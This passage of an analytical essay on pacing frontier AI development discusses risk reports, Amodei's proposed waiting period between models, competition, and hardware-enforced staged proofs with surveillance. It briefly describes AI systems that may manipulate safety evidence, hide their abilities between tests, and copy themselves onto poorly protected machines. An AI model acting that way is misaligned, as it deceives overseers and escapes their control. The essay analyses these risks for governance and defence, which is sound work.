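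Companies therefore add arguments about what a model can do and whether people would catch it in time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment "very unlikely", and considers it "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm from it. If "very unlikely" means 5 per cent and the risks are independent, the chance that none of 20 models has the problem is only 36 per cent. The risks surely aren't independent, since the company trains its models in similar ways, and a misaligned model wouldn't always cause a catastrophe. But nobody knows how to turn these verbal judgements into a reliable figure for a long sequence of models.

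The same report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, so an AI system already helps to judge whether AI systems are safe. Its opinion is useful only if it is competent and honest, whereas the usefulness of a proof it might supply wouldn't depend on either. Anthropic also warns in its policy that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, the assessors should consider that the systems may have manipulated the evidence.

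### Waiting before the next model

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes a legal "speed limit" on using one AI model to help build the next. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei also proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and wider control of the pace of development.

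Anthropic has started with 14 days as an experiment. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between the two figures to investors' expectations and the race with other companies. The company also postponed the first phase of training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that more than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work.

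In Omohundro's plan, engineers may use a system to build its successor once they have proved the system safe. Under Amodei's speed limit they may do so once enough time has passed. A wait isn't evidence of safety in itself, but it gives people time to find problems. Suppose a model has a serious fault that people would take 60 days to discover on average, with the same chance of discovery each day. The chance that they find it within $t$ days is about

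$$1-e^{-t/60},$$

which is 21 per cent for 14 days, 63 per cent for 60 days and 78 per cent for 90 days. If the fault appears only when the model does AI research, people may not find it during the wait at all, because the rule keeps the model away from that work. Amodei's other proposals matter here, since a government that had seen the test results could block the model.

The wait would slow AI progress only modestly. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively, and the postponed training run by only two or three days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only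 126 days*, calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from models by the same group, the AI Futures Project, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

### Jumps in capability

Stages are most useful when each system is only a little more capable than the last. Anthropic's risk report lists sudden changes in capability or behaviour as a limitation of its assessment. If a model learns between rounds of testing to hide its abilities, testers can't discover this from its predecessor's good results.

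A jump in capability wouldn't invalidate a proof like the one for the budget guard, but a more capable agent might be better at finding errors in the engineers' model. Staged limits backed by proof are therefore safer against jumps than limits backed by tests, but only to the extent that the hardware and the specification are sound.

Faster progress causes a similar problem even without a jump. Based on the figures in Anthropic's policy, capability inputs grow about 1.7-fold in 90 days at the normal rate and about threefold at the doubled rate. By the end of a 90-day review that was once adequate, newer models would be much further ahead of the one under review. METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier (AP, 2026).

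### Costs and competitors

Proofs and limits also take time and computing power. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If verification adds three weeks to each stage, a company with a 13-week lead would lose it during the fifth stage to rivals that skip verification. AI systems that write proofs quickly could reduce the delay, but they would also speed up the rivals.

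One company's care has a limited effect on the total risk. Suppose two companies each go through 20 stages, with a 99 per cent chance of success at each stage, and a failure at either company would be a catastrophe. Each company then has an 82 per cent chance of getting through all 20 stages. If their risks are independent, the chance that both succeed is 0.82 × 0.82, or 67 per cent. If one company raises its overall chance of success to 99 per cent, the chance that both succeed is still only 81 per cent, because the other company's chance is still 82 per cent.

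Anthropic changed its policy for this reason. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow if others don't. It argues that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly let the company adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Both positions are understandable, but together they mean that companies may loosen their limits when competition is strongest.

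Amodei thinks competition can also spread responsible practices. When people join Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he has found that those companies then become much more interested in it. This may spread measures that are easy to adopt, such as publishing risk reports. It is less likely to spread long delays, because a company that delays may lose the customers and staff who give it influence.

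Lifland doubts that a slowdown within the United States would be enough, because he thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The same choice arises for Safe-AI Scaffolding, because its sequence of proofs offers no protection against developers who don't use it.

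### Stopping harmful systems early

Omohundro answered that the new infrastructure must also detect harmful systems and stop them, preferably before anyone deploys them. He expected this to become more important as robotics, biotechnology and nanotechnology gave such systems more ways to do damage.

Tegmark and Omohundro would first secure nuclear weapons and high-risk biological laboratories, then the processors that run advanced AI, the factories that make them and their supply chains. They note that controlling these could also limit how fast the most advanced AI develops. The law would require all powerful hardware to be provably compliant. They compare this to medicine, where companies must satisfy a regulator before selling a drug, except that the hardware would enforce the rule automatically. It would not run a system whose developer had skipped a stage.

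Raising capability in stages works only while dangerous systems need hardware that someone controls. Models that anyone can download already run on ordinary rented computers, and in tests some have installed copies of themselves on poorly protected machines. Stopping such a system means finding every copy, which is much easier if the system is detected early.

Early detection requires surveillance, which Omohundro accepted might be necessary. Society would have to balance it against freedom, and that would be difficult even with an accurate detector. Suppose data centres run 100 million jobs a year, of which 100 are dangerous. A detector that catches 99 per cent of the dangerous jobs and wrongly flags one harmless job in 1,000 would find 99 dangerous jobs and raise about 100,000 false alarms. Inspectors would have to look into customers' private work on about 1,000 harmless jobs for each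 dangerous one they found.

Omohundro hoped that monitoring limited to defined dangers could provably keep everything else private. Cryptography offers a partial method, the zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A customer might use one to show that a program stays within its computing limit without sharing the program.

The surveillance protects privacy where people can define the danger exactly, as with a limit on computing power. Nobody has an exact definition of a program that will manipulate voters or look for new ways round its guard. A narrow list of forbidden behaviour would miss such programs, and a broad one would expose many harmless programs to inspection. Whoever writes the list would also gain a lot of power over other people's work. Omohundro wanted the early systems to help design institutions that could hold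 such power safely, but the surveillance would have to start before those systems had finished the design.
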